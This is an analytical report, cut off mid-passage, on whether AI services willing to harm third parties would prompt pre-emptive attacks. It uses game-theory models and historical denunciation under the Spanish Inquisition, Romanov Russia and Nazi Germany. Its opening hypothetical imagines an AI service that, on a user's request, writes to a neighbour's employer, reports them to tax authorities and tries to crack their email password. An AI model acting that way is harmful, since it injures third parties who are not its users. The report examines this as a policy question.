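# AI services that let anyone act against anyone else, and the pressure to strike first

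## The question, and when fear makes people strike first

Two neighbours have fallen out over the wall between their gardens. Each uses an AI service, a program that takes requests in plain language and then writes, searches, fills in forms and operates other software. Suppose the service will also use these abilities to harm other people. Either neighbour could tell it to ruin the other, and within an hour it could write to the other's employer, send a report to the tax office, publish any embarrassing material it found and start trying to crack the other's email password. Neither wants this, and both would settle for not speaking for years. But each knows that the other has the same service and could type the request in a minute.

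Would either neighbour strike first purely because the other might? If so, what would happen in a country where everyone has such a service? The answers bear on how an AI service should handle requests that would hurt other people. The person who makes a request is the service's *user*. A *third party* is anyone affected by what the system does who is neither its user nor the company deploying it, so each neighbour is a third party to the other's requests. Every AI service has a *third-party harm policy*, the rule it follows when a request would hurt a third party, even if that rule is simply to comply. An obvious worry about a permissive policy is that malicious people will take advantage of it. The worry examined here is that people without malice will do so too, because they are afraid of everyone else who can.

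A *pre-emptive strike* harms someone because the striker expects that person to strike soon. A *predatory strike* harms someone for gain or spite, whether or not the striker fears them. A pre-emptive striker would stop if she could be sure the other side wouldn't attack, but reassurance doesn't stop a predator, who prefers a harmless target. Permissive rules might produce much predation and very little pre-emption, or the reverse, and the remedies would differ.

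People have had similar tools before. Under the Spanish Inquisition and under Stalin, ordinary people could turn a powerful institution against a neighbour by *denunciation*, which means reporting alleged wrongdoing to an authority that can punish it. Today, people can pay websites to attack anyone's internet connection. These cases can show whether fear drives people to act first, but only if we know how people would behave if it did, and under what conditions fear should have no effect. Philosophers and nuclear strategists worked out most of this.

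### From Hobbes to the nuclear strategists

Hobbes gave the argument its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). He began from the premise that people are roughly equal in their power to harm, since even the weakest can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". Because anyone can be a danger, everyone has grounds for "diffidence", by which he meant distrust. The most reasonable protection is then "anticipation", which means mastering others by force or trickery before they can do the same. Hobbes listed diffidence as one of three causes of quarrel. The other two are competition, which makes men attack for gain, and glory, which makes them attack over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". In this report's terms, attacks driven by competition or glory are predatory, and attacks driven by diffidence are pre-emptive.

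Hobbes also saw how the motives connect, since a few predators are enough to make everyone else dangerous. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they cannot survive for long near such people by only defending themselves, so they must attack too. His remedy was a common power strong enough to keep all of them in awe. This remedy works less well against denunciation, because people who denounce their neighbours use the common power itself as a weapon, and whoever reaches it first can direct it against the other.

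Three centuries later the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether the spiral of distrust could trap people who reason well. He wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) for the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, with nuclear war in mind. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other thinks he is about to shoot, and so on. "If surprise carries an advantage", Schelling wrote, it is worth averting it by striking first.

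Schelling tried to build a model in which each rung of the ladder adds a little to the danger, so that a small initial risk grows into a large one, but the obvious model did not work this way. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. He then supposed that each side might attack through madness or accident, with a probability that both sides know. If that probability is 0.2 for each, the value of their situation drops from 1 to 0.64, but both still do better by holding back. The risk does not make them any more likely to attack, and since each can see this about the other, there is nothing further to fear. If the probability for even one side goes above 0.5, the other should attack at once, the first side can work that out, and both attack. There was no gradual build-up between these outcomes, even when Schelling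 let the players move in turn, with each turn standing for another round of "he thinks I think".

Schelling found three conditions that bring the build-up back. The simplest is nervousness. If fright makes a man more likely to shoot by accident, and the other man can see that he is frightened, each one's fear feeds the other's. The second is a group that votes on whether to attack, where members differ in how much danger it takes to persuade them. The third is a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A side that grows more worried will sensibly set its system to react to weaker evidence. That makes a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side reason to do the same. Ordinary people meet all three conditions, because they are nervous, differ from one another, and read ambiguous signs, such as a neighbour who has stopped saying good morning.

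Schelling noted that it can help a person to be *unable* to surprise his enemy, since the enemy then has less to fear from him. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) turned these ideas into a general account of when states threaten each other without meaning to. He started from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters eat well if they all keep to their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a rabbit. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers peace if the other keeps it but prefers to strike if the other will. International politics adds the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, so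 they respond in kind. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy able to do that inevitably threatened anyone else with a coast or colonies.

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence. Arms races depend on whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack, while sudden war depends on whether, with the weapons already in hand, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's blow. The second variable is whether people can tell attack and defence apart. If they can, those who only want safety can buy purely defensive equipment, recognise each other by it, and take alarm only when somebody starts to acquire offensive equipment. Jervis thought that a defensive advantage could only ease the dilemma, but that a clear difference between offensive and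 defensive postures would nearly abolish it.

He also gave a reason to doubt that any of this applies to neighbours. Within a society, people can make themselves safer without threatening anyone except criminals, by putting bars on their windows, avoiding dark streets or moving house. An AI service that secures its users' accounts or answers false accusations against them offers the same kind of protection. The security dilemma arises when the most effective protection available is to hurt the other person. Jervis allowed that this can happen within a society too. His example was a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. He thought the dilemma could account for many shootings of innocent people, though racism might also play a part.

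The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the same reasoning to classify dangerous technologies. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a world of "easy nukes", where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. People destroy cities there because some small fraction of any large population will want to. In a second world, "safe first strike", only great powers have nuclear weapons, but whoever strikes first destroys the enemy's whole arsenal and survives almost unharmed. Mutual fear could make governments with ordinary motives rush to war there, even if both wanted peace. Bostrom notes that, by nuclear strategists' usual account, the Cold War became more stable in the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate, especially submarine-launched missiles.

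Bostrom was writing about harm on the scale of civilisation, so his categories apply to quarrelling neighbours only by analogy. The analogy is still useful because an AI service that will attack anyone on request could combine the two worlds. Like easy nukes, it gives everyone a weapon, including the few who would enjoy using it. Whether it also resembles the safe first strike depends on how much a strike reduces the victim's ability to retaliate.

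Writers on AI have so far applied this logic mainly to larger players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models states or firms racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) considers conflict between humans and AIs. The case of the two neighbours needs a separate model at the scale of individuals, in which the AI serves both sides and is not itself a party to the conflict.

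### When one frightened person strikes

Peace counts as 0 for one of the neighbours, and her gains and losses are measured against it. The burden of striking is *c*, which includes money, time, skill, the risk of punishment and any guilt. If she strikes a neighbour who would have left her alone, she gains *g*, which might be money, the disputed strip of garden or satisfaction. If he strikes and she has not, she loses *L*. If he strikes after she has already hit him, she loses *M*, which is less than *L* to the extent that her strike weakened his.

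| | He strikes | He keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| She strikes | −M − c | g − c |
| She keeps the peace | −L | 0 |

Now let *p* be the chance, as she sees it, that he will strike. On average, striking is worth −pM + (1 − p)g − c to her, and waiting is worth −pL. Striking is the better choice when the first quantity is larger than the second, which rearranges to

p(L − M) + (1 − p)g > c

The two terms on the left represent the two motives. L − M, the *first-strike advantage*, is how much acting first reduces the harm the other person can still do. We multiply it by p because it counts only if he was going to strike, whereas the gain g counts only if he was not.

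When g is 0, fear is her only reason to strike, and she does so when p is greater than c/(L − M). For example, if an undefended blow would do her 100 units of harm and a weakened one 40, striking first spares her 60. She might have to hire an investigator, learn to break into an account or spend weeks on a strike. If that money and effort is equivalent to 45 units, she strikes only when she thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.75. If a service does the work and c drops to 6, the threshold drops to 0.10. She will then strike on a much weaker suspicion, although she is no more vindictive and he is no more dangerous than before.

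A low cost does this only when there is also an advantage to striking first. Suppose her strike does nothing to weaken his, so that M equals L. The first term is then zero, and with g at 0, fear alone cannot justify striking, even if she is certain he will attack, as long as striking costs something. She may still want to hurt him, but that is a different motive. If her strike weakens his only a little, the threshold is high. With a cost of 6 and M at 90 instead of 40, it is 0.60.

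Reducing the harm to those who wait has a similar effect. If courts or employers could undo most of the damage of a false accusation, so that L fell from 100 to 60 while M stayed at 40, the threshold at a cost of 6 would rise from 0.10 to 0.30. Jervis gave a similar example, a proposed "safety net" for white Rhodesians in the 1970s that would have guaranteed a fair price for the property of any who left. He expected this to persuade more of them to stay. Without it, each had reason to leave before the others, because late leavers would get less.

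Letting g back in shows how hard it can be to keep the motives apart. Give her a gain of 5 from hurting a peaceful neighbour, a small satisfaction that would never have moved her by itself. When a strike costs 45, this hardly matters, and the threshold goes from 0.75 to 0.73. When a strike costs 6, the threshold goes from 0.10 to 0.02. At that price a little spite and a little fear, neither of them sufficient alone, add up to an attack. Four kinds of person come out of the comparison:

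| Where her cost c lies | What she does |
|---|---|
| Below both g and L − M | Strikes whatever he does |
| Above g, below L − M | Keeps the peace if he will, strikes if he will |
| Below g, above L − M | Strikes if he is peaceful, holds back if he is not |
| Above both | Never strikes |

The question is about the person in the second row, the only one in an assurance game. The third row describes a bully, who has reason to hold back if the other person is ready to strike. If everyone were a bully, wider access to the weapon could make people leave each other alone.

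Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, asked how likely an American attack would have to seem to the Soviet government before it preferred to attack first. He called this threshold the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) used it to argue against a proposal to strengthen deterrence by placing slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. A surprise attack could destroy these missiles on the ground, so they would add little to American retaliation but a great deal to an American first strike. Each side would then need less suspicion that the other was about to attack before it preferred to strike first. An AI service that is good at attacking and bad at protecting would be the same kind of weapon.

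Two quantities in the inequality are open to dispute. One is how far an AI service can lower *c*. It can give people skill and save them effort, but it may not ease their conscience. If moral reluctance accounted for 30 of the original 45, *c* cannot fall below 30 and the threshold cannot fall below 0.50, so people would still need a lot of fear to strike first. However, typing a request may weigh less on people than doing the deed themselves. The model doesn't address this, but the historical cases provide a good deal of evidence.

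The other is *p*, which is her belief and may be wrong. Schelling remarked that even if the idea of an escalating spiral is a mistake, people who believe a situation is explosive may "respond by exploding". Someone who has read about three neighbourhood feuds in a week may put *p* at 0.15 when the true figure is 0.01. That error is enough to make her attack if her threshold is 0.10, but not if it is 0.75.

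### How fear spreads

So far we have taken her p as given. In a society, p depends on what other people do, which depends on their own estimates of p. A small example shows how sensitive this can be.

Suppose there are 100 people, any two of whom may quarrel. Five of them, the predators, strike whatever happens. Each of the other 95 strikes only if the share of people striking exceeds a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly over a range 50 percentage points wide. If the range starts at 10 per cent, even the most fearful of the 95 will strike only when more than 10 per cent of people are striking. Only the predators are, so nobody joins them and the share stays at 5 per cent.

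If the band moves down to start at 0.03, the five predators alarm the few people with thresholds between 0.03 and 0.05, and the share striking rises to 9 per cent. That alarms people with thresholds up to 0.09, which raises the share to 16 per cent, then 30, then 56. By then the share exceeds the highest threshold in the population, so everyone strikes. The number of predators has not changed, and ninety-five of the hundred people would have preferred peace throughout.

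A small change in cost is enough to move the band that far. If everyone's first-strike advantage is 60, as above, then a threshold of 0.10 means a cost of 6 and a threshold of 0.03 means a cost of 1.8. Cutting the cost of a strike by 4.2 for every person, on a scale where an undefended blow does 100 of harm, therefore raises the share who strike from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. On either side of the critical point, lowering the cost would have no visible effect. An observer who saw the cost fall steadily without any rise in attacks might reasonably conclude that cost does not matter, even though the next cut could lead everyone to strike.

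A scare could also end the peaceful version. With the band starting at 0.10, striking stays at 5 per cent if it begins there. But if a scandal or rumour convinced people that 20 per cent of others were striking, everyone with a threshold below 0.20 would strike too. That would bring the true figure to 24 per cent, and it would keep climbing until everyone was striking. The tipping point is a little under 16 per cent, and a scare that falls short of it dies away.

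Striking stops spreading when people's thresholds vary widely, and especially when many people are too scrupulous, too secure or too indifferent to strike at any level of danger. If the band of thresholds is twice as wide, still starting at 0.03, striking climbs slowly and stops at 43 per cent. The gaps between one person's threshold and the next are wider, so each round of alarm leads fewer people to strike than the last.

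This example uses simplifications that make panic easy. It treats every quarrel as a meeting with a random stranger, but real neighbours have years of evidence about each other. It also assumes that everyone knows how many people are striking. When denunciations are secret, nobody knows, and people have to rely on rumour.

In the formal version of the argument, the players reason through every step before anyone moves, so it needs no rounds or counting. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, study two players who each know their own cost of aggression but not the other's. A loss *d* from being peaceful when the other attacks replaces the first-strike advantage, and a smaller first-mover gain *μ* replaces g. Costs are uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. A player whose cost is below μ attacks regardless. A player whose cost is slightly above μ would rather not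 attack, but does so because the opponent might be one of these natural aggressors. Players with somewhat higher costs must then consider both groups, and so on.

The spiral stops only if someone's cost of attacking is above d, because such a person will not attack even when sure of being attacked. In their formula, if d is 60, μ is 3 and the highest cost in the population is 100, about 3 per cent of people attack out of greed and another 4 per cent out of fear. If the highest cost is 61, 5 per cent attack out of greed and 70 per cent out of fear. If it is below 60, everyone attacks, however rare the natural aggressors are, provided there are some. Ellsberg had suggested much the same in a footnote, that mutual fear matters most when the critical risks on both sides are low.

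Baliga and Sjöström also show that talk can prevent conflict, even though everyone, including the worst aggressor, wants the other side to stay peaceful and will promise whatever achieves that. Talk can help because players between the most peaceable and the most aggressive want above all to know what the other side will do, so that they can match it, and they will accept a greater risk of conflict to find out. In the equilibrium the two economists construct, these middle players send a tough message, while the most peaceable and the most aggressive both send a mild one. Two tough messages lead to peace, because no natural aggressor would have sent one. A tough message and a mild one lead to conflict. After two mild messages, the peaceable players hold back despite the risk that the other side is an aggressor. Fear no longer spreads from player to player, because the middle players who would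 have spread it have sent tough messages instead. If the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent is small enough, peace becomes almost certain.

The result depends on natural aggressors being very rare and on the two sides being able to exchange messages. Neighbours can talk to each other, but someone who fears an attack from any of a thousand strangers online has nobody to talk to. The same paper warns that an outsider who stands to gain from conflict can use talk to make the fear worse.

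The paper also reviews several famous wars and finds that greed and fear cannot be separated as motives. Russia's wish to control the straits out of the Black Sea could have come from either, and Tsar Nicholas I probably felt both, along with some injured honour. The motives of denouncers and attackers are no easier to identify, and their own accounts are weak evidence because they have an incentive to say they acted from fear rather than spite. The conditions under which they acted are better evidence, because the model implies that fear should produce strikes in some conditions and not in others.

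### Four questions for every case

The price of the instrument is the smaller part of the burden on a person who strikes. In a small town, the burden of denouncing someone may be mostly shame, and in a state that punishes false witness it may be mostly danger. A service that does the work for its user has its most direct effect on this burden, and the threshold for striking falls in proportion. A lighter burden also makes attacks easier for predators, who need no fear to strike, so a subsequent rise in attacks is consistent with either fear or predation.

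The advantage of striking first depends on whether the strike disarms the target. Killing an enemy disarms him, and so does having him arrested. Knocking out his internet connection for ten minutes does not, unless something decisive happens in that time. Public accusation is harder to classify. The accused man can still accuse in return, but if people dismiss whatever he says as revenge, the first accuser has disarmed him. In the neighbours' dispute, if the injured neighbour can still use his phone to ask his own service to reply in full, M is close to L and there is almost nothing to gain by striking early.

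Can the target retaliate? This overlaps with disarming but adds a risk that the table of payoffs left out, because a neighbour who meant no harm may hit back if struck. Jervis observed that nuclear weapons made defence impossible but had the effect of a strong defence, since an attacker could expect destruction in return. Victims of denunciation can retaliate through *counter-denunciation*, in which they or their families denounce the denouncer, usually to a rival authority. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas built a model of civil war around that possibility. Retaliation can keep the peace only if people foresee it, and once it starts it can also prolong a feud.

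*Traceability* is how easily the target can find out who was behind an attack or accusation. Without it, the power to retaliate deters nobody. Nuclear strategists could mostly take it for granted, because with two superpowers there was little doubt about who had fired. It becomes central when people can use secret informers and hired attackers. Suppose a person loses 6 by striking first, 100 from an undefended blow and 40 from a weakened one, and that a peaceful target who identifies his attacker always hits back with whatever he has left. If he always identifies her, she must think the chance that he will attack is above 0.46 before striking first is worthwhile. If he identifies her one time in ten, that threshold falls to 0.16, and if he never does, it goes back to 0.10.

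## Denouncing for protection and denouncing from spite: the Spanish Inquisition and Romanov Russia

The Spanish Crown set up the Inquisition around 1480 to find Christians who secretly practised Judaism. Its judges, the inquisitors, never told the accused exactly what the charge was, and they kept the time and place of the offence vague so that he couldn't work out who had reported him. They typically arrested him and auctioned his possessions one by one to pay for his keep in jail. The tribunal of Valencia convicted 99.4 per cent of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530. Because an accusation did so much harm and was so hard to trace, anyone who feared a neighbour had good reason to denounce him first.

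In *Denunciation and Social Control* (2017), the sociologist Patrick Bergemann compares whom people denounced in Spain between 1486 and 1502 and in Russia between 1613 and 1649, under the first Romanov tsars. He argues that people in both places denounced others mainly out of self-interest, but that their aims depended on what the authorities offered them.

### Two models of denunciation

In Bergemann's *coercion model*, the authorities threaten people who keep quiet or reward people who talk. People denounce others to escape the threat or collect the reward, so they give the authorities whatever they think the authorities want. In his *volunteer model*, the authorities are just as eager to hear accusations but offer nothing for them. People come forward for their own reasons, mostly to hurt a rival and rise in the community at the rival's expense. Bergemann calls both models ideal types,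 and real cases can mix them.

He considered two other explanations, ideology and ethnic hatred, and thought neither could account for denunciation in general. Historians of modern Europe have found few denunciations that showed real ideological fervour and many that were false. Ethnic hatred cannot explain why people so often denounced members of their own group.

Denouncers rarely gave honest accounts of their motives, so Bergemann tested the models by looking at whom they denounced. He expected volunteers to denounce people who lived near them, because ruining a stranger in another town brings no local advantage. They would know their targets fairly well, since a feud needs regular contact, and would pick people of similar standing, whose position they could hope to take. Most people have few enemies, so volunteers would usually name one person, and the offence need not be one the authorities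 especially cared about. People under coercion would name more people, and more of the kind the authorities were looking for. He expected many false accusations under both models.

### How the grace period worked

The Inquisition's main targets were *conversos*, Jews who had converted to Christianity and their descendants. Inquisitors travelled for much of the year. When they reached a town, they had a sermon preached and then published an Edict of Grace, which gave people thirty or forty days to come forward. Henry Charles Lea's *A History of the Inquisition of Spain* (1922) sets out the terms in force from 1484. People who confessed fully and repented within the period escaped death, life imprisonment and confiscation, though they had to do penance and might have to give part of their property to the war against the Moors. A full confession included everything they knew about other people's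 heresies, so they had to inform on others to protect themselves.

After the grace period, the penalty for someone who confessed depended on whether a witness had already testified against him. Under Article VIII of the Inquisition's 1484 instructions, he lost his property if he confessed first, but the inquisitors otherwise treated him much like those who had confessed on time. If a witness had testified first, they could imprison him for life.

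Suppose two converso women once kept a Jewish fast together. If neither mentions it, the inquisitors may never find out. If one confesses it, she must name the other, who is then in grave danger if she has not come forward herself. The second woman is hardly safer if she has confessed to other things but left out the fast to protect her friend, because the inquisitors took an incomplete confession as proof of false repentance. Each honest confession therefore made silence more dangerous for everyone who shared the secret.

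According to Lea, the inquisitors let people who came in under the edict say as much or as little as they liked, without questioning them. They wrote down what each person said and later held any omissions against them. Andrés González, a parish priest in Talavera, tried to be first by confessing before the inquisitors had published any edict in his district. They arrested him soon afterwards, heard ten witnesses whose evidence largely confirmed what he had by then admitted, and had him burned in 1486. In Valencia, Bergemann reports, the Inquisition later tried 88 per cent of those who had cooperated during the grace period. By 1500 conversos knew that the promise was worthless. The inquisitors replaced the Edict of Grace with an Edict of Faith, which asked for denunciations but offered no protection.

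### Soria before and after 1500

Bergemann used this change as his test. Inquisitors' notaries in the diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma, in north-central Spain, recorded 554 complaints between 1486 and 1502. He excluded 86 made by Jews, because the threat behind the Edict of Grace applied only to conversos. He assigned the 171 remaining complaints from before 1500 to the coercion model and the 297 from 1500 on to the volunteer model.

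| | Before 1500 | From 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Accused lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| Average distance when villages differed | 108 km | 73 km |
| Close relationship | 27% | 51% |
| Distant relationship | 56% | 29% |
| Accused was of the same sex | 68% | 80% |
| Similar level of occupation | 46% | 55% |
| Denouncer named several people | 23% | 13% |
| Accusation of Jewish practices | 46% | 27% |
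| Accused was already dead | 25% | 5% |

Every difference was in the direction he predicted. Only the difference in occupation could easily be chance, because the notaries recorded both people's occupations in just 65 cases. A close relationship could mean doing business together, visiting each other's houses or talking directly, while a distant one included knowing the accused through a friend or having overheard him. When accuser and accused lived in different villages, the median distance between them fell from 96 kilometres to 30.

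A quarter of the denunciations in the earlier period were of dead people, which is the most revealing figure. Denouncing the dead is useless to someone who wants to ruin a rival, but it is a good way to look cooperative while doing little harm to the living. It could still hurt the dead person's family, since the Inquisition put the dead on trial.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only five of the 554 complaints date from 1493 to 1499, so Bergemann is in effect comparing the years up to 1492 with the years from 1500. In between, the Crown expelled all Jews who refused to convert. With no openly Jewish neighbours left, there may have been fewer Jewish practices to report. Earlier visits may also have used up many of the accusations against the dead. Neither explanation shows as easily why people began to denounce closer acquaintances.

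Bergemann also could not tell which of the remaining accusers were conversos and which were Old Christians, who had no Jewish ancestry and had never been under the same pressure. He cites studies of other Spanish towns where conversos made most of the accusations. He adds that if Old Christians had made most of the accusations in Soria, the pattern should not have changed in 1500. In this second argument, he assumes that the edict caused the change, which is what he set out to show.

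It is also unclear whether anyone denounced others voluntarily after 1500. Bergemann writes that people no longer suffered for keeping quiet, but Lea describes an edict that inquisitors in Sicily issued in 1500, which gave people fifteen days to report any heresy they knew of and threatened to prosecute those who didn't as abettors. He thought the edict used in Spain that year was probably the same. If so, the inquisitors had withdrawn the promise but kept a threat. Bergemann's result may still hold, because remaining pressure should have made the later denunciations look more like the earlier ones, and they still differed. But we can be less sure that any particular accuser acted from spite. In Madrid in 1569, a man denounced two members of the royal guard the day after he heard the edict read, over things he had thought nothing of until then.

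### The Sovereign's Word and Deed

Russia in 1613 was recovering from famine, invasion and the rapid fall of several rulers. The new tsar, sixteen-year-old Mikhail Romanov, took an older rule that nobles had to report treason and extended it to all classes. If someone declared that he knew of a "Sovereign's Word" (treasonable talk) or a "Sovereign's Deed" (a treasonable act), the local official had to open an inquiry. The authorities never defined the offence, and they investigated drunken remarks about the tsar as zealously as plots. Reporting was compulsory in theory, but people who kept quiet showed no fear of punishment, so Bergemann treats this as a volunteer system.

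Prisoners were the exception. They widely believed that information about treason could get them released, and a man being beaten by officials could make them stop by shouting that he knew of a Sovereign's Word. Bergemann took 453 denunciations from Moscow's archives, excluded 39 by nobles and three from before 1613, and compared the 177 made by people in custody with the 234 made by free people.

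| | Prisoners | Free people |
|---|---|---|
| Accused came from the same region | 81% | 88% |
| Accused had the same social status | 35% | 45% |
| Denouncer accused several people | 18% | 3% |
| Denouncer named nobody | 32% | 7% |
| Denouncer demanded to tell the tsar in person | 46% | 6% |
| Officials judged the accusation false | 74% | 28% |

The first two differences are small enough to be chance. The others are large, and are consistent with prisoners denouncing people to gain their own release and free people doing so to harm someone. Some denouncers who admitted lying explained why. Sixty-five per cent of prisoners, but only 18 per cent of free people, said they had sought some benefit from the authorities, while 2 per cent of prisoners and 18 per cent of free people admitted to spite. Bergemann concedes that prisoners may have been more willing to lie than other Russians. He could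 not properly test two of his hypotheses in the Russian case, because the files contain little about personal relationships and the tsar's officials had no preferred type of traitor.

Free Russians did all this at considerable risk. Officials questioned the denouncer as well as the accused, sometimes together. They could jail either during the inquiry, and torture a denouncer they suspected of holding something back. *Patrick Bergemann's "Judge Thy Neighbor"* (Bergemann 2019), a blog post about his later book, describes two Cossacks who quarrelled in August 1626. Ivashko Vezema said he was sick of Ortem Zharenyi's boasting and had already reported him to the sovereign. Zharenyi replied, "I wipe myself with your reports." Vezema denounced him for this, because a written report would have contained the tsar's name. Zharenyi said he had meant only Vezema's spoken reports, which could not properly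 have included it. The authorities decided that Vezema had twisted Zharenyi's words, and had Vezema beaten with cudgels.

Vezema acted openly against a man who knew who he was, and he gained nothing from it. People who run such risks over an insult do not need to be afraid of anyone to strike. In terms of the threshold model, hurting a peaceful neighbour was worth more to them than what they risked by striking, including a possible beating.

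### Fear of a neighbour or fear of the inquisitor

The converso who confessed in the grace period was afraid partly of her neighbours, since the inquisitors would probably learn about her from them. Her protection came entirely from the inquisitors, who promised to treat her more gently if she talked, whoever she named. Naming Juan did not stop Ana from naming her. It did not even stop Juan from doing so, because the Inquisition gave accusations made from prison the same consideration as any others.

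Someone who strikes pre-emptively has to hit the particular person she fears, but someone who denounces others to gain an authority's protection can name a stranger, a distant acquaintance or a dead man. Many people in Soria did so before 1500, which is strong evidence against reading the grace period as a wave of neighbours striking at each other first. It was closer to a requirement to give the inquisitors names in return for protection.

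The threshold model still describes part of the decision, because a person who had already confessed lost less if someone denounced her. Suppose that being denounced does 100 units of harm to someone who has kept quiet and 40 to someone who has confessed, and that confessing itself does 15 units of harm through the penance, the payment and the shame of informing. She should confess if she thinks the chance of being denounced is above 0.25. If the inquisitors usually prosecute people who have confessed, the 40 might rise to 90. Confessing would then spare her at most 10 units of harm and still do 15, so she should keep quiet even if she is certain to be denounced.

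Spain's Moriscos, Muslims forced to convert and their descendants, seem to have reached that point a century later. Philip II asked the pope to let them confess without informing on each other, but the pope refused. Lea records that the Inquisition opened a grace period for them in August 1599 and extended it to eighteen months. Thirteen people came forward, and even they shielded their friends. This may reflect loyalty as well as distrust, since inquisitors had long complained that Moriscos would confess their own offences but not betray their neighbours.

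People who did fear a particular person could sometimes protect themselves by confessing first instead of denouncing that person. In 1581 two men, Juan González and Bartolomé Benito, separately accused themselves of having told their wives that fornication was no sin. Lea thought they were afraid that their wives would report them. Each man received a fine and a penance, but his confession did his wife no harm. Like the window bars that Jervis described, this kind of confession protected a person without threatening anyone else. The Edict of Grace took that option away by requiring people who confessed to accuse others too.

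Bergemann's evidence for the years after 1500 cannot separate fear from spite. Whether a woman denounces a neighbour because she hates him or because she expects him to denounce her, she will name only one person, an acquaintance of similar standing who lives nearby. His volunteer model explains this pattern by rivalry and has no separate category for people who denounced out of fear, so it would count them as volunteers. Six people in the Soria files, all after 1500, admitted "past enmity" with the person they accused, but people can also fear their enemies. The notaries' summaries seldom give more detail about motive.

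### Freedom to direct the authorities' power

Bergemann concludes that social control is strongest when a regime gives people "maximum freedom to direct its coercive power". By social control he means making people conform, and false accusations can do this as well as true ones. When people inform voluntarily, a small police force is enough, because it can wait for reports instead of enforcing threats. People also resent each other rather than the regime, which they would blame if it had forced them to inform. Some are even grateful to the authorities for settling a quarrel.

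This conclusion goes well beyond his data. The Spanish and Russian files record who accused whom, but not how obedient people were or how secure the regime was. For the claim about cost, he compares the size of the secret police in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, and he grants in a note that the difference surely had other causes too. The files do support the narrower claim that people accuse those close to them when an authority stops paying for accusations and merely accepts them.

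Bergemann's later book, *Judge Thy Neighbor* (2019), added Nazi Germany as a third case. Its publisher prints endorsements from four scholars, including Kalyvas, who calls denunciation "poorly studied and understood", and the sociologist Randall Collins, who highlights how unreliable information and petty grievances can swamp a regime, but none of the endorsements tests the argument. The historian Angela Rustemeyer provides a more useful challenge. She argued in 2006 that Russians denounced out of loyalty, because they believed that the tsar's honour was sacred. Bergemann replies that there were too many false accusations for that. But 72 per cent of free people's accusations were not found false by officials, and a true accusation could come from loyalty, spite or both.

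Fear of being denounced can also make people withdraw. Bergemann expects people who know that anyone might report them to speak more carefully and see less of each other. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, he cited research on East Germany, where people kept their distance from most acquaintances and trusted only a few, often relatives. He also said in the interview that false reporting spreads only where investigation is weak, because careful investigators dismiss spiteful reports and often punish the people who make them. Russia's law code of 1649 included three articles on punishing false denouncers.

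The historian Henry Kamen, whom Bergemann quotes, found that fear of the Inquisition was almost absent from many Spanish Christian communities with little internal conflict. Where people refused to inform, Kamen wrote, "the tribunal was impotent". Bergemann is cautious about treating closeness as a defence, because people in close-knit communities also tend to have more enemies in them.

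## Denunciation in Nazi Germany and the Stalinist Soviet Union

The historian Jan Gross anticipated Bergemann's view that a regime controls people best by letting them direct its power. Gross studied eastern Poland, which the Soviet army occupied from September 1939 until the Germans invaded in June 1941. In a 1982 article, and at greater length in his book *Revolution from Abroad* (1988), he argued that the Soviet state was powerful there because any inhabitant could use it against any other. Someone with a grudge could report his neighbour and have the secret police take him away, and the neighbour could have done the same to him a day earlier. Nobody was safe, including people who had already denounced others.

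The Soviet case is the closest historical match to an AI service that acts against anyone at any user's request. One difference is that Soviet officials could ignore a report or arrest the person who made it, whereas the imagined service always complies and never punishes the user for asking. But a report took little effort and an arrest left its target unable to strike back, so frightened people had good reason to strike first. Gross was explaining where the state's power came from. Measuring how often people used that power out of fear requires records of who reported whom and why, and the fullest studies of such records are of German police files.

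### Who set the Gestapo to work

The Gestapo, Nazi Germany's secret political police, was much smaller than its reputation suggested. *Social Penetration and Police Action*, by the historian Klaus-Michael Mallmann (1997), reports one officer for every 25,000 people in Prussia in 1935, and one for about every 10,500 in industrial Saxony a year or two later. With so few officers, the Gestapo could not watch the whole population and depended on other people for information.

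The sociologist Reinhard Mann (1979), in *Politische Penetration und gesellschaftliche Reaktion*, was one of the first to measure this dependence. About 70 per cent of the Düsseldorf Gestapo's files on individuals survive. He sampled 825 of them and recorded what had started each case between 1933 and 1944.

| What started the case | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the public | 213 | 26% |
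| Other policing bodies | 139 | 17% |
| The Gestapo's own observations and informers | 127 | 15% |
| Statements made under interrogation | 110 | 13% |
| Local and state authorities | 57 | 7% |
| Nazi organisations | 52 | 6% |
| Firms | 24 | 3% |
| Not known | 103 | 13% |

Mann thought the public's true share was at least a third. Nazi organisations often passed on what local people had told them, and many files begin with a stock phrase meaning that the office had "learned" something, with no source given.

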